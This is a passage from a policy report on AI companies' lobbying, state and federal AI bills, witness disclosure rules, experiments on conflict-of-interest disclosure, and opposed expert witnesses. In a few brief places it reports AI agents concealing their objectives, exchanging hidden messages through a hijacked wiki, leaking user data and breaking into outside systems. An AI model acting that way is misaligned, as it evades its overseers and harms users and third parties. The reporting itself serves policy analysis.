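These positions are less contradictory than they look, because Altman had told Hirono that licences were for much more powerful future models, and a company can reasonably think that GPT-3 needed no special rules. But on both continents OpenAI welcomed rules for models it had not yet built and resisted rules for the ones it was selling. This roughly fits the critics' claim that talk of future catastrophe protects companies from regulation in the present. OpenAI's resistance also counts against the theory that it wanted barriers to new competitors, because the rules it resisted would have burdened small developers more than OpenAI.

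### State bills and small developers

The best way to test the barrier theory is to look at who has to comply. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report serious incidents and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act ended up with a similar revenue threshold.

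In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies. A company that wanted regulation to drive out small rivals would have opposed those exemptions.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic first asked legislators to change the bill, including by removing a new state agency and the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted much of what it asked for, and Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support, but the governor vetoed it. In his December post, Amodei wrote that the bill could not have become law unless at least one large company stayed neutral. He said he had spent weeks drafting alternatives and trying to soften the industry's opposition, and that an investor had threatened him for not opposing the bill outright. Few outsiders can check his account of those conversations, and it makes him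 look good, but it is consistent with Anthropic's published letters.

He gave a similar account of SB 53, saying that Anthropic had written a stronger draft and that the bill's author had to weaken the final version so that another large company would at least stay neutral. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked California's governor to let companies comply by meeting federal or European commitments instead.

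Anthropic was less supportive of the RAISE Act. In June 2025 Clark said the company had no official position, but the bill seemed too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that he had designed it not to apply to them. Gounardes had the stronger argument, since Anthropic was one of the few companies the bill did cover. Concern for small firms can be an excuse to oppose a rule that would mostly burden large ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the Act in December, after changes brought it closer to SB 53.

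### Election money

Donors' election spending is better evidence of which laws they want than what they say, because it costs them more. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Some of its advertisements attacked his past work for the software company Palantir and did not mention AI.

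OpenAI did not fund the group, and Brockman is entitled to his own political views. But senators who hear OpenAI welcome state safety laws should know that its president paid for a campaign against the author of such a law.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safety rules. Amodei said in December that part of the purpose was to counter Leading the Future. The gift is consistent with what he has told Congress, but it does not prove that he is right about the danger, because a company that expected to profit from regulation would spend the same way. It also makes it hard to argue that the AI industry as a whole wants any one kind of law, since its members are paying to defeat each other's candidates.

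### Anthropic's draft bill

In 2025 Anthropic's private lobbying seems to have matched its public position on state laws. Amodei publicly opposed a Senate proposal to bar states from passing AI laws for ten years and suggested a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that, at about the same time, the White House was annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against White House policies.

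The comparison became less favourable on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would inspect developers and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

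Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

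The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.

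Anthropic had publicly asked for a power to block models that failed independent tests. The draft contained such a power, but it was much harder to use than most readers of the June proposal would have expected. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended parts of the text in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the threshold of 50 casualties came from Californian law. That is accurate, but in SB 53 the number helps determine what companies must plan for and report, while in the draft it limits when the government can stop them, which makes a high threshold a much bigger concession in the draft.

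Cimino conceded more on federal pre-emption. Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised new wording that would leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure developers can shut down their models. He offered only further discussion on blocking and the threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the retreat four days after the leak.

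In December Amodei went further, saying that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter, and that the pre-emption clause had been too broad. He also said that he had not read the draft, and that it was a quick attempt to put part of Anthropic's published framework into legal language for offices that had asked for it. If so, the draft is weak evidence of what he believes and better evidence of what his staff thought the company wanted. But if haste alone explained the mistakes, some should have hurt Anthropic and others helped it, and those that drew complaints mostly protected the company. Hashim did find some provisions stronger than FRONTIER's, on security, containment failures and AI that automates research, so the draft did not simply favour Anthropic.

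Amodei also argued that having to explain its decisions to a judge would force an agency to be rigorous, whereas an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody makes it justify them. He acknowledged that this sounds like a company protecting itself. Officials had also recently used broad powers against Anthropic, when the Defense Department declared it a supply-chain risk during a dispute with the company. His argument for judicial review is reasonable, but it gives no reason for the court to weigh only the harm of blocking.

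### The share prospectus

On 26 October, ten days after the leak, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares. The State of AI had argued in September that Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk for years with little consequence, and that a signed filing would be a better test. The law supports this argument, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a prospectus that misstates an important fact or leaves out one they needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they took reasonable care.

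In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages on risk in a filing of roughly 300, and called them perhaps the wildest risk disclosures from any company preparing to go public. The most quoted passage warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On its face, Anthropic had told investors what Amodei had been telling governments, in a document they could sue over if it was misleading.

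Mowshowitz (2026), who had criticised the draft bill, argued instead in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had played the danger down. On his reading, the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering, and understated how much Anthropic was willing to pay for safety.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which supports Mowshowitz. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that advanced AI could pose such risks without proper safeguards. This is a statement about what people have said, so it was true as soon as Hubinger posted his estimate and would remain true if AI turned out to be harmless. Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity is a far stronger claim.

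Lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because leaving out one that later comes true can cost the company billions, while including one that never does costs almost nothing. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers would mention extinction with probability 0.99 if the danger were serious and 0.95 if it were not, given how many employees had talked about it. The likelihood ratio is about 1.04, so a regulator who began at 10% should move to about 10.4%. The length of the risk section is weak evidence for the same reason. The section also covers the quarrel with the Pentagon and how damage to Amodei's reputation could affect the business.

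Specific statements about existing products are much more useful. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models had already shown capabilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. Investors could sue over these statements if they were false, and customers will not find them attractive. The statement about weapons also fits the forecast Amodei gave senators in 2023.

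Anthropic's lawyers had another reason to be frank about problems that had already happened. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors pursue a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned that security failures might occur when it already knew of one. Anthropic's lawyers wrote that people "have been" able to get round the company's safeguards and may do so again.

Anthropic's prospectus is poor evidence for the theory that extinction warnings are advertisements. It opened with scientific discovery, economic growth and cures for major diseases, and mentioned extinction only in the risk section, in cautious language. If Anthropic thought the warnings sold shares, it would have put them at the front. The prospectus did make large claims for the technology, comparing its likely effects favourably with those of electricity and the internet, but it did not base those claims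 on the danger.

Mowshowitz found a more troubling difference between what Anthropic told investors and what it told lawmakers. By his reading of the investor material, the company's central strategy is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei has asked lawmakers to slow this process with compulsory waiting periods. The two messages are compatible if Anthropic wants everyone to slow down together and intends to race until they do. But a senator who had heard only the request for waiting periods would have missed how much of Anthropic's business depends on the process they would delay.

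### Slower training and later launches

Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, except by admitting outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic did slow down slightly. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had put off training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage where Amodei gave the length of the delay as "at least six weeks, from November to January". The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

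Releasing a new model six weeks late might cost Anthropic roughly $800 million in sales, less anything it recovers afterwards. This assumes the model would have raised sales by 10% from about $1.3 billion a week, the company's average in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. That is a lot to lose for a purely symbolic delay, although it is under 5% of that quarter's revenue. Rivals could add to the loss by winning customers in the meantime.

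The delay probably has a tiny effect on the danger itself. AI Futures Project forecasters estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This difference is not surprising, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and its competitors did not stop.

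The cost to Anthropic is evidence of whether Amodei means what he says, while the figure of two to three days is evidence of whether voluntary delays by one company make anyone safer. A regulator can accept the delay as a sign of sincerity and still conclude that it is no substitute for a rule. The AI Futures Project also has an interest here, because it wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement, and low estimates of what companies achieve alone help its case. Lifland did call Amodei's essay a step in the right direction.

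OpenAI delayed a launch and paused training in September 2026. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists what OpenAI had admitted since the breach of Hugging Face in July, including that its agents had also taken over a German wiki to exchange hidden messages, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broken into a non-public Australian government health portal. A company with that record might pause because it fears its models, or because it fears regulators and lawsuits. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's beliefs than it would have been before the breach. It may well have done more good than Anthropic's pause, if it let engineers fix a fault that had already caused harm.

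### Public comments and private influence

Case histories like these depend on which documents happen to leak. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied a more systematic record, the comments anyone can submit when a US federal agency considers a rule or requests information. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests, used a language model to extract the sources cited in each, and compared types of commenter.

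They were testing a theory called information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. The results mostly contradicted it. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses did not reliably cite their own work more often than others did, but when they did cite it, 64% of it was research that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

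Counting citations is a crude way to measure evidence, because a company that describes an unpublished test of its own model may tell an agency more than a professor with thirty footnotes. But officials can check the footnotes, and Tran and colleagues fairly point out that companies demanding evidence-based policy supply less evidence than their critics. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual businesses, so some firms may leave legal citations to them.

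Tran and colleagues say that comments alone do not seem to produce capture, since companies have other ways to reach officials. Wei and colleagues asked experts about these in 17 interviews in 2024. After agenda-setting and direct advocacy, the experts most often mentioned influence over academics, in 10 interviews, and the management of information, in nine. Officials' deference to prestigious companies and influence through the media each came up in seven. Wei and colleagues had shown the experts a list of possible channels before asking about them, which may have raised the counts. Even so, most of these channels would leave no trace in a federal docket.

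Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and the record since then supports this fear better than the fear of high barriers to entry. OpenAI resisted duties on its existing models in Europe, three of the largest developers fought a California bill that exempted small ones, and Leading the Future spent money against the legislator who wrote a state safety law. Anthropic has often taken the other side, but its draft bill would have replaced state laws with a federal law that made it harder to stop a dangerous model. These cases are weak evidence about whether companies want to restrict open models, but they suggest that when a frontier developer asks for regulation, a regulator should check which existing laws the proposal would remove.

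## What disclosure does, and where it fails

Officials learned about many of these interests late, from a leak, a lawsuit or a reporter. They could learn sooner if witnesses had to declare their interests before testifying. Congress has a rule of this kind, but it misses most of the interests that matter in AI, and in several experiments declaring an interest made advice worse.

### What witnesses must reveal now

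The US House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rule, clause 2(g)(5) of its Rule XI, requires witnesses who do not appear on behalf of a government to provide a curriculum vitae and two disclosures (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The first is the amount and source of any federal grant or contract, or any grant, contract or payment from a foreign government, that relates to the subject of the hearing and that the witness, or an organisation the witness represents, received in the past 36 months. The second is whether the witness is a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

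The rule does not cover private shareholdings, options or stakes in investment funds. It also leaves out salaries, consultancy fees from companies and grants from private foundations. An executive of a frontier developer would therefore have to report being an officer and any relevant defence contracts the company held, but not a billion dollars in shares. An engineer who had left the company with $3 million in stock might have nothing to report.

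Individual committees can ask for more than the House rule requires. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), the Natural Resources Committee also asks witnesses about lawsuits involving the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee asks about foreign contracts still under negotiation. Neither addition covers share ownership. Some committees may turn away a witness who files no disclosure statement, but the House rule itself sets no penalty for an incomplete one.

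A resolution introduced in 2021 would have barred witnesses who knowingly and wilfully failed to disclose, but the House never adopted it. According to Legilist (2021), it would also have replaced the question about interested organisations with a narrower one about foreign money. That change would have removed the part of the rule most relevant to AI companies.

The Senate has no equivalent rule for all its committees. Its standing rules require most witnesses to file a statement a day in advance and leave other requirements to each committee. At the hearing of 16 May 2023, the chair, Blumenthal, introduced the witnesses by their jobs. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he gives dates that place Altman at Y Combinator when OpenAI began. The dates were a good clue that Y Combinator might own part of OpenAI, but no rule required anyone to disclose a stake.

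In Britain, House of Commons select committees ask people who send written evidence to introduce themselves and explain why they are writing. A shareholder could comply by giving a job title, without mentioning the shares. The journal *Nature* is much stricter, requiring authors to declare consultancy fees, patents, and shares in companies that could gain or lose from the article. It also suggests that they declare any interest that would embarrass them if it came out later.

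| Body | Jobs and posts | Shares and options | Stakes held through funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House | Yes, for directors, officers, advisers and other fiduciaries | No | No |
| US Senate | Usually in the chair's introduction | No general rule | No general rule |
| UK House of Commons | In the witness's own introduction | Mostly up to the witness, or to members' questions | The same |
| *Nature* | Yes | Yes | Yes, except diversified mutual funds and investment trusts |

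A strict policy achieves little if nobody enforces it. The University of St Andrews' *Conflicts of Interest* (2025) notes that institutions have taken only limited action over breaches. Casper and colleagues identified company ties for five authors who had listed only their universities in an article meant for policymakers.

### Why a true but incomplete answer is usually legal

The federal perjury statute, section 1621 of the criminal code, does not cover literally true answers, even when they mislead. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that the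 lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. A senator who has only a few minutes for questions and no list of the witness's assets will often miss such an evasion.

Section 1001 also makes it a crime to conceal an important fact by a trick or scheme. But silence generally counts as concealment only if the person had a legal duty to speak. In 2008 an appeals court threw out concealment convictions against David Safavian, a former federal official, because he had no such duty. Another statute, on obstructing congressional inquiries, can cover misleading statements, but prosecutors must prove a corrupt purpose. So a witness who doesn't mention a stake in a fund at a policy hearing has usually broken no law.

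Section 1001 applies to documents that a law or rule requires people to submit to Congress, so it probably covers a knowingly false entry on a House disclosure form even if the witness isn't under oath. If the House required witnesses to list their shares, deliberately leaving some out could be a crime.

### Two experiments in which disclosure backfired

The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from an experiment with jars of coins, reported by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some students advised others, called estimators, on how much money each jar held. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full design. The 147 participants at Carnegie Mellon University worked through six jars, each containing between $10 and $30. Advisers could examine each jar closely. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten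 seconds from three feet away. They earned more the closer they came to the true value.

The researchers paid one group of advisers when the people they advised made accurate estimates, and the other two groups when the estimates were high. In one of those two groups, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. The averages for each jar or round were as follows.

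| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4. After reading the note, estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, which was too little to offset the extra exaggeration and could have been chance. Their errors grew, and they earned less. Advisers seem to have earned more, though that difference was not quite statistically significant.

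The jars held $18.16 on average, so the estimators who read the disclosure were almost exactly right as a group. The students tended to undervalue the coins, and the inflated advice happened to push their average up towards the truth. Individually, the estimators who read the disclosure still did worse, because their answers were more scattered. Cain recognised that this complicated the result and describes a second experiment, in which 261 people took part and the estimates were of the prices of four houses near the university. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for all four houses and wrote the disclosure out by hand. Estimators now discounted the advice significantly, and in the right direction, but disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as before.

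Disclosure can also make people more likely to choose what benefits their adviser, as *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports. In the first experiment, one person in each of 120 pairs of strangers advised the other on which of two dice to roll for prizes. Almost everyone in an earlier test had preferred die A, but most of the advisers would get a roll only if the other person chose die B. The share of choosers who took the worse die was 42% when these advisers didn't disclose this and 76% when they had to.

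The choosers trusted the advice less and liked their choice less, but felt more uncomfortable about turning the adviser down. With prizes worth more than twice as much, the share choosing the worse die rose from 30% to 75%. The pressure was weaker when the researchers told the chooser privately about the adviser's incentive. In that experiment, 53% took the worse die, compared with 75% when the adviser disclosed the incentive.

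### Whether the same thing would happen in a committee

These experiments involved small sums and mostly people who had just met. A congressional committee has staff, records and months to think, so some of the explanations for the results apply to it better than others.

The first explanation is moral licence. Advisers who have admitted a conflict may feel they have warned the listener and can now say what suits them. The evidence is mixed. In the Pittsburgh experiment, 88% of advisers who disclosed recommended the worse die, compared with 77% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. But among advisers who earned a roll, 62% of those who had disclosed picked the better die for themselves, compared with 33% of those who had not. Advisers who had not disclosed may have picked the worse die to convince themselves that their advice had been honest.

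Disclosing a conflict to a committee could also make witnesses feel less guilty about taking a side, but the effect should be stronger for some than for others. A chief executive who already sees the job as defending the company feels little guilt that disclosure could relieve. An academic who normally tries to be impartial feels more, and might argue more freely for a funder's position after naming the funder.

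An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice exaggerates it to compensate. In the cheap-talk model, any fixed correction creates this problem, and it also arises in congressional testimony whenever nobody can check the claim. A witness who expects senators to halve an estimate of the chance of catastrophe can double it first, and one who benefits from reassuring them can shrink it. Both have less freedom with a test result that other people can reproduce, or with a probability they have already given in public.

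Because of anchoring, people who hear a number tend to stay close to it even when they know they should ignore it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States, after suggesting answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted to push their answers up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the warnings had no significant effect. Expertise is not much protection either. In research Cain cites, a house's asking price swayed estate agents' valuations.

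Senators who hear that the chance of extinction is 25% will probably anchor on that figure, even if they know the speaker owns shares in an AI company. Staff can help by writing down their own estimate before they read the testimony. They can also find someone with no stake to assess the same claim. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that listeners discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. Unbiased advice is hard to find in this field because nearly every expert has a stake.

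Social pressure is the least likely of these effects to occur in a public hearing. Once an adviser has disclosed a conflict, the listener may feel that the adviser is asking for a favour, as the choosers in Pittsburgh did, or may worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that the second worry arose whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and whether the conflict was large or small. Senators, however, routinely accuse witnesses, and Hawley asked Amodei who owned Anthropic without any sign of embarrassment. Members also decide how to vote later, away from the witness, and Sah and her co-authors found that privacy and a chance to reconsider both reduced the pressure to comply. The experiments more closely resemble a private meeting between a senator and an executive whose company employs people in the senator's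 state.

Disclosure can also work as a credential. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a disclosure could make readers trust a blogger more because they took it as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about what they had read. This problem is acute for AI witnesses because "chief executive of OpenAI" is both a reason to listen to Altman and a conflict of interest. A member who arrives halfway through a hearing may not have time to separate the two, as committee staff do.

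More encouragingly, Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* suggests from experiments that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary in markets where advisers compete for clients. Executives who testify repeatedly also have reputations to protect, but that restrains them only if their mistakes come to light. A forecast of human extinction, unlike an estimate of the coins in a jar, may go untested for decades.

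Disclosure can also change which conflicts people accept. In experiments where advisers could choose how they earned money, those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. An academic could avoid one by turning down a consultancy before testifying, but a founder could not easily sell their shares, because that might mean giving up control of the company.

Cain and Banker (2020) are more sceptical about encouraging results. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A listener can disregard a liar, but a sincere executive with a large shareholding may be partly right, and disclosing the shareholding does not show which of the executive's claims are correct.

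### A form for AI witnesses

The experiments are a good argument against relying on a brief spoken declaration at the start of a hearing, but a weaker one against collecting the facts in advance, when staff can use them to prepare questions. Congress could extend the House form along the following lines and apply it in both chambers.

| Entry | What the witness would list |
|---|---|
| Equity and options | Every holding in a company that develops AI or supplies its chips, data centres or power, including unvested awards, with the value in broad bands |
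| Funds | Private funds and family vehicles that hold such shares; diversified index funds would be exempt |
| Employer and funders | Pay, grants, fees and free computing time over the past 36 months, with the original donor if the money came through another organisation |
| Pending bills | Bills on which the employer or main funder has lobbied, the position it took, and what the witness could gain or lose |
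| Limits on speech | Non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements, any company approval of the testimony, and the cost of breaking the terms |
| Earlier estimates | Probabilities and dates the witness has given to the public, investors or other governments, with reasons for any change |

The clerk should publish the form before the hearing, because members might hear a disclosure made in person as a request or a sign of candour. The list of earlier estimates would make strategic exaggeration riskier. It would also put the reputations of people like Marcus and Bengio on the record without treating their beliefs as conflicts of interest. A campaigner would have to fill in the same form as a chip maker, which matters because a non-profit's donors can be as hard to identify as a company's investors.

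Witnesses should have to write "none" where they have nothing to declare. As in the earlier worked example, ruling out a stake can change a regulator's estimate more than confirming one. A certified "none" could therefore be the most informative entry on the form, as long as someone occasionally checks these entries.

The form would take a small non-profit longer to complete than a company with a legal department, and it might discourage a former employee from testifying at all. OpenAI's old exit agreements forbade signers to mention that the agreements existed, so a witness who answered truthfully could be sued. A committee could receive that answer in confidence, and the House rule already allows redactions for privacy and security.

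The form would have changed the exchange in which Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman could have written "none" for direct shares, but he would have had to list his interest through the Y Combinator fund, and his interest through Sequoia if he held it then. He would also have had to list his stake in Helion, the fusion company, as a holding in a power supplier. Kennedy's staff would have seen all this before the hearing. Kennedy could have asked how much the fund stake was worth and whether OpenAI might buy electricity from Helion, instead of asking whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman would have been unlikely to give the same short answer with a signed list in front of the senator.

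Kennedy would have learned more from this about Altman's finances than about the merits of a licensing agency. The last entry on the form, for earlier estimates, might have been more useful to the committee. Blumenthal himself had to bring up Altman's 2015 blog post about the threat to humanity. If Altman had listed the post on the form, he would have had to say whether he still believed it, and a senator could have asked him how likely he thought extinction was.

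## Opposed witnesses, independent panels and verification

Even a complete list of Altman's investments would not have shown senators whether AI is dangerous. To learn that without relying on his honesty, they needed evidence his interests could not shape, such as testimony from someone who stood to gain by contradicting him, or a test result that others could check.

### Witnesses with opposite stakes

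Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the cheap-talk model to two experts in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). The experts speak in turn, and the second hears the first. Hearing both is always better than hearing one if they are biased in opposite directions, but if they are biased in the same direction, the regulator learns no more from the pair than from the less biased expert alone.

A version of the earlier example shows why. The danger is 0.40. One expert wants restrictions 0.05 stricter than the danger justifies, and the other wants them 0.05 looser. The regulator accepts the alarmed expert's number unless the reassuring expert gives one at least 0.10 lower, in which case it accepts that one instead. If the alarmed expert honestly reports 0.40, the reassuring expert gains nothing by objecting, because the highest number the regulator would accept from them is 0.30, which is as far from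 the 0.35 they want as 0.40 is. If the alarmed expert exaggerates to 0.45, the reassuring expert can answer 0.35 and get exactly that, which leaves the alarmed expert worse off than if they had told the truth.

Now replace the reassuring expert with a second alarmed one. Both want 0.45, so neither has any reason to correct the other.

These results assume that both experts know the true danger, that the regulator knows how biased each one is, and that neither bias is extreme. The rule in the example also fails for dangers below 0.10, because a number 0.10 lower would be negative. For AI, the weakest assumption is that both experts know the true danger. LeCun could have disputed Amodei's general view of language models in 2023, but he had not seen Anthropic's study of biological weapons, so he could not have told senators whether Amodei summarised it fairly. An opposed witness is much more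 useful if the committee lets them read the same documents, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

The witnesses also have to disagree about the question at hand. Huang and Amodei have opposite interests in export controls, but a ban on large models would hurt both of them. A senator who asked them about a ban might therefore mistake a shared interest for agreement between opponents. All three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing were worried about AI, so a sceptic from Meta would have added more than another worried professor.

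House rules help somewhat by letting the minority's members insist on at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose once the majority calls a hearing. Krishna and Morgan also found that the regulator can learn everything if the first expert can reply to the second. Hearings rarely allow this, because members question witnesses in short turns and the witnesses seldom question each other.

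Partisans can also be better at finding evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole consider an investigator whose pay depends on the decision that follows. Suppose a committee will tighten its rules if it sees only evidence of danger, loosen them if it sees only evidence of safety, and otherwise leave them alone. A search for either kind of evidence succeeds 40% of the time, and the committee pays a neutral investigator only if the rules change. Searching only for evidence of danger gives this investigator a 40% chance of payment. Searching for both kinds raises the chance only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because finding both leaves the rules unchanged. The second search adds just 8 percentage points, and an investigator who finds both kinds has a reason to hide one.

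If the committee instead hires an advocate for each side and pays whichever one wins, searching raises each advocate's chance of payment from zero to 24% (0.4 × 0.6). That is three times the neutral investigator's incentive to make the second search. The argument is weaker if the neutral investigator is a government scientist on a fixed salary who cares about being thorough. It also assumes that advocates can hide evidence but not fake it, and that both can afford to search. A frontier developer can spend millions of dollars testing its own model, which few campaign groups could match.

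Calling equal numbers of witnesses from each side can also misrepresent the evidence. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles on climate change in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it, although climate scientists were far less divided. Experts disagree widely about extinction from AI, so a panel with both sides is fair. Other questions are more settled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's own models got into other organisations' real computer systems during tests. A witness who denied that this happens should not get half the time. A chair can reduce the problem by asking witnesses what share of their colleagues agree with them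 and checking their answers against surveys.

### Keeping people with a stake off the panel

Scientific committees usually handle conflicts of interest by limiting what a person with a stake may do. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses whether substances and occupations cause cancer, lets experts with a relevant conflict attend as "invited specialists". They can share what they know but cannot chair the meeting, write the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final classification.

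The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review pointed out that it had none. The policy treats a strong opinion as a bias rather than a conflict if the person has nothing to gain from it. It deals with bias by putting people who disagree on the same team, and reserves exclusion mainly for people with something to gain. This approach is close to the test of identifiable gain, and it would let Bengio and Marcus serve together.

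American law is more lenient. A federal criminal statute bars members of advisory committees who serve as temporary government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. But the official who appoints them can waive the ban by certifying in writing that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The statute does not cover members who represent an industry. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security put Altman, Amodei and Huang on a board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, together with academics and civil rights leaders. All three were well informed, and their companies all stood to gain or lose from the board's advice.

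The strictest approach comes from the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines adopted in 2008 describe the industry's conflict with public health as irreconcilable, and advise officials to meet companies only when strictly necessary and in public. This approach would work badly for AI because a regulator who refused to meet frontier developers would learn little about their unreleased models, whereas scientists can study smokers without a cigarette company's permission. AI also has large benefits, so a developer's interests conflict with the public's on only some questions.

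### The influenza advice of 2009

An expert body can have an interest in raising alarm. On 11 June 2009, the World Health Organization declared H1N1 influenza (swine flu) a pandemic. Governments spent billions of dollars on vaccines and antiviral drugs, but the disease turned out milder than many had feared.

A year later Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that scientists who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had done paid work for companies that made them. The scientists had declared these ties in other publications, but WHO had not published them with the guidance. WHO was also keeping secret the names of the members of the committee that advised its director-general, Margaret Chan, on declaring the pandemic. Critics added that WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics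 on its website weeks before the declaration.

Chan replied that commercial interests had never entered her decisions. WHO said that the phrase on its website had never been part of the formal definition, and that secrecy protected the committee's members from outside pressure. WHO published the members' names and declared interests after the pandemic ended in August 2010.

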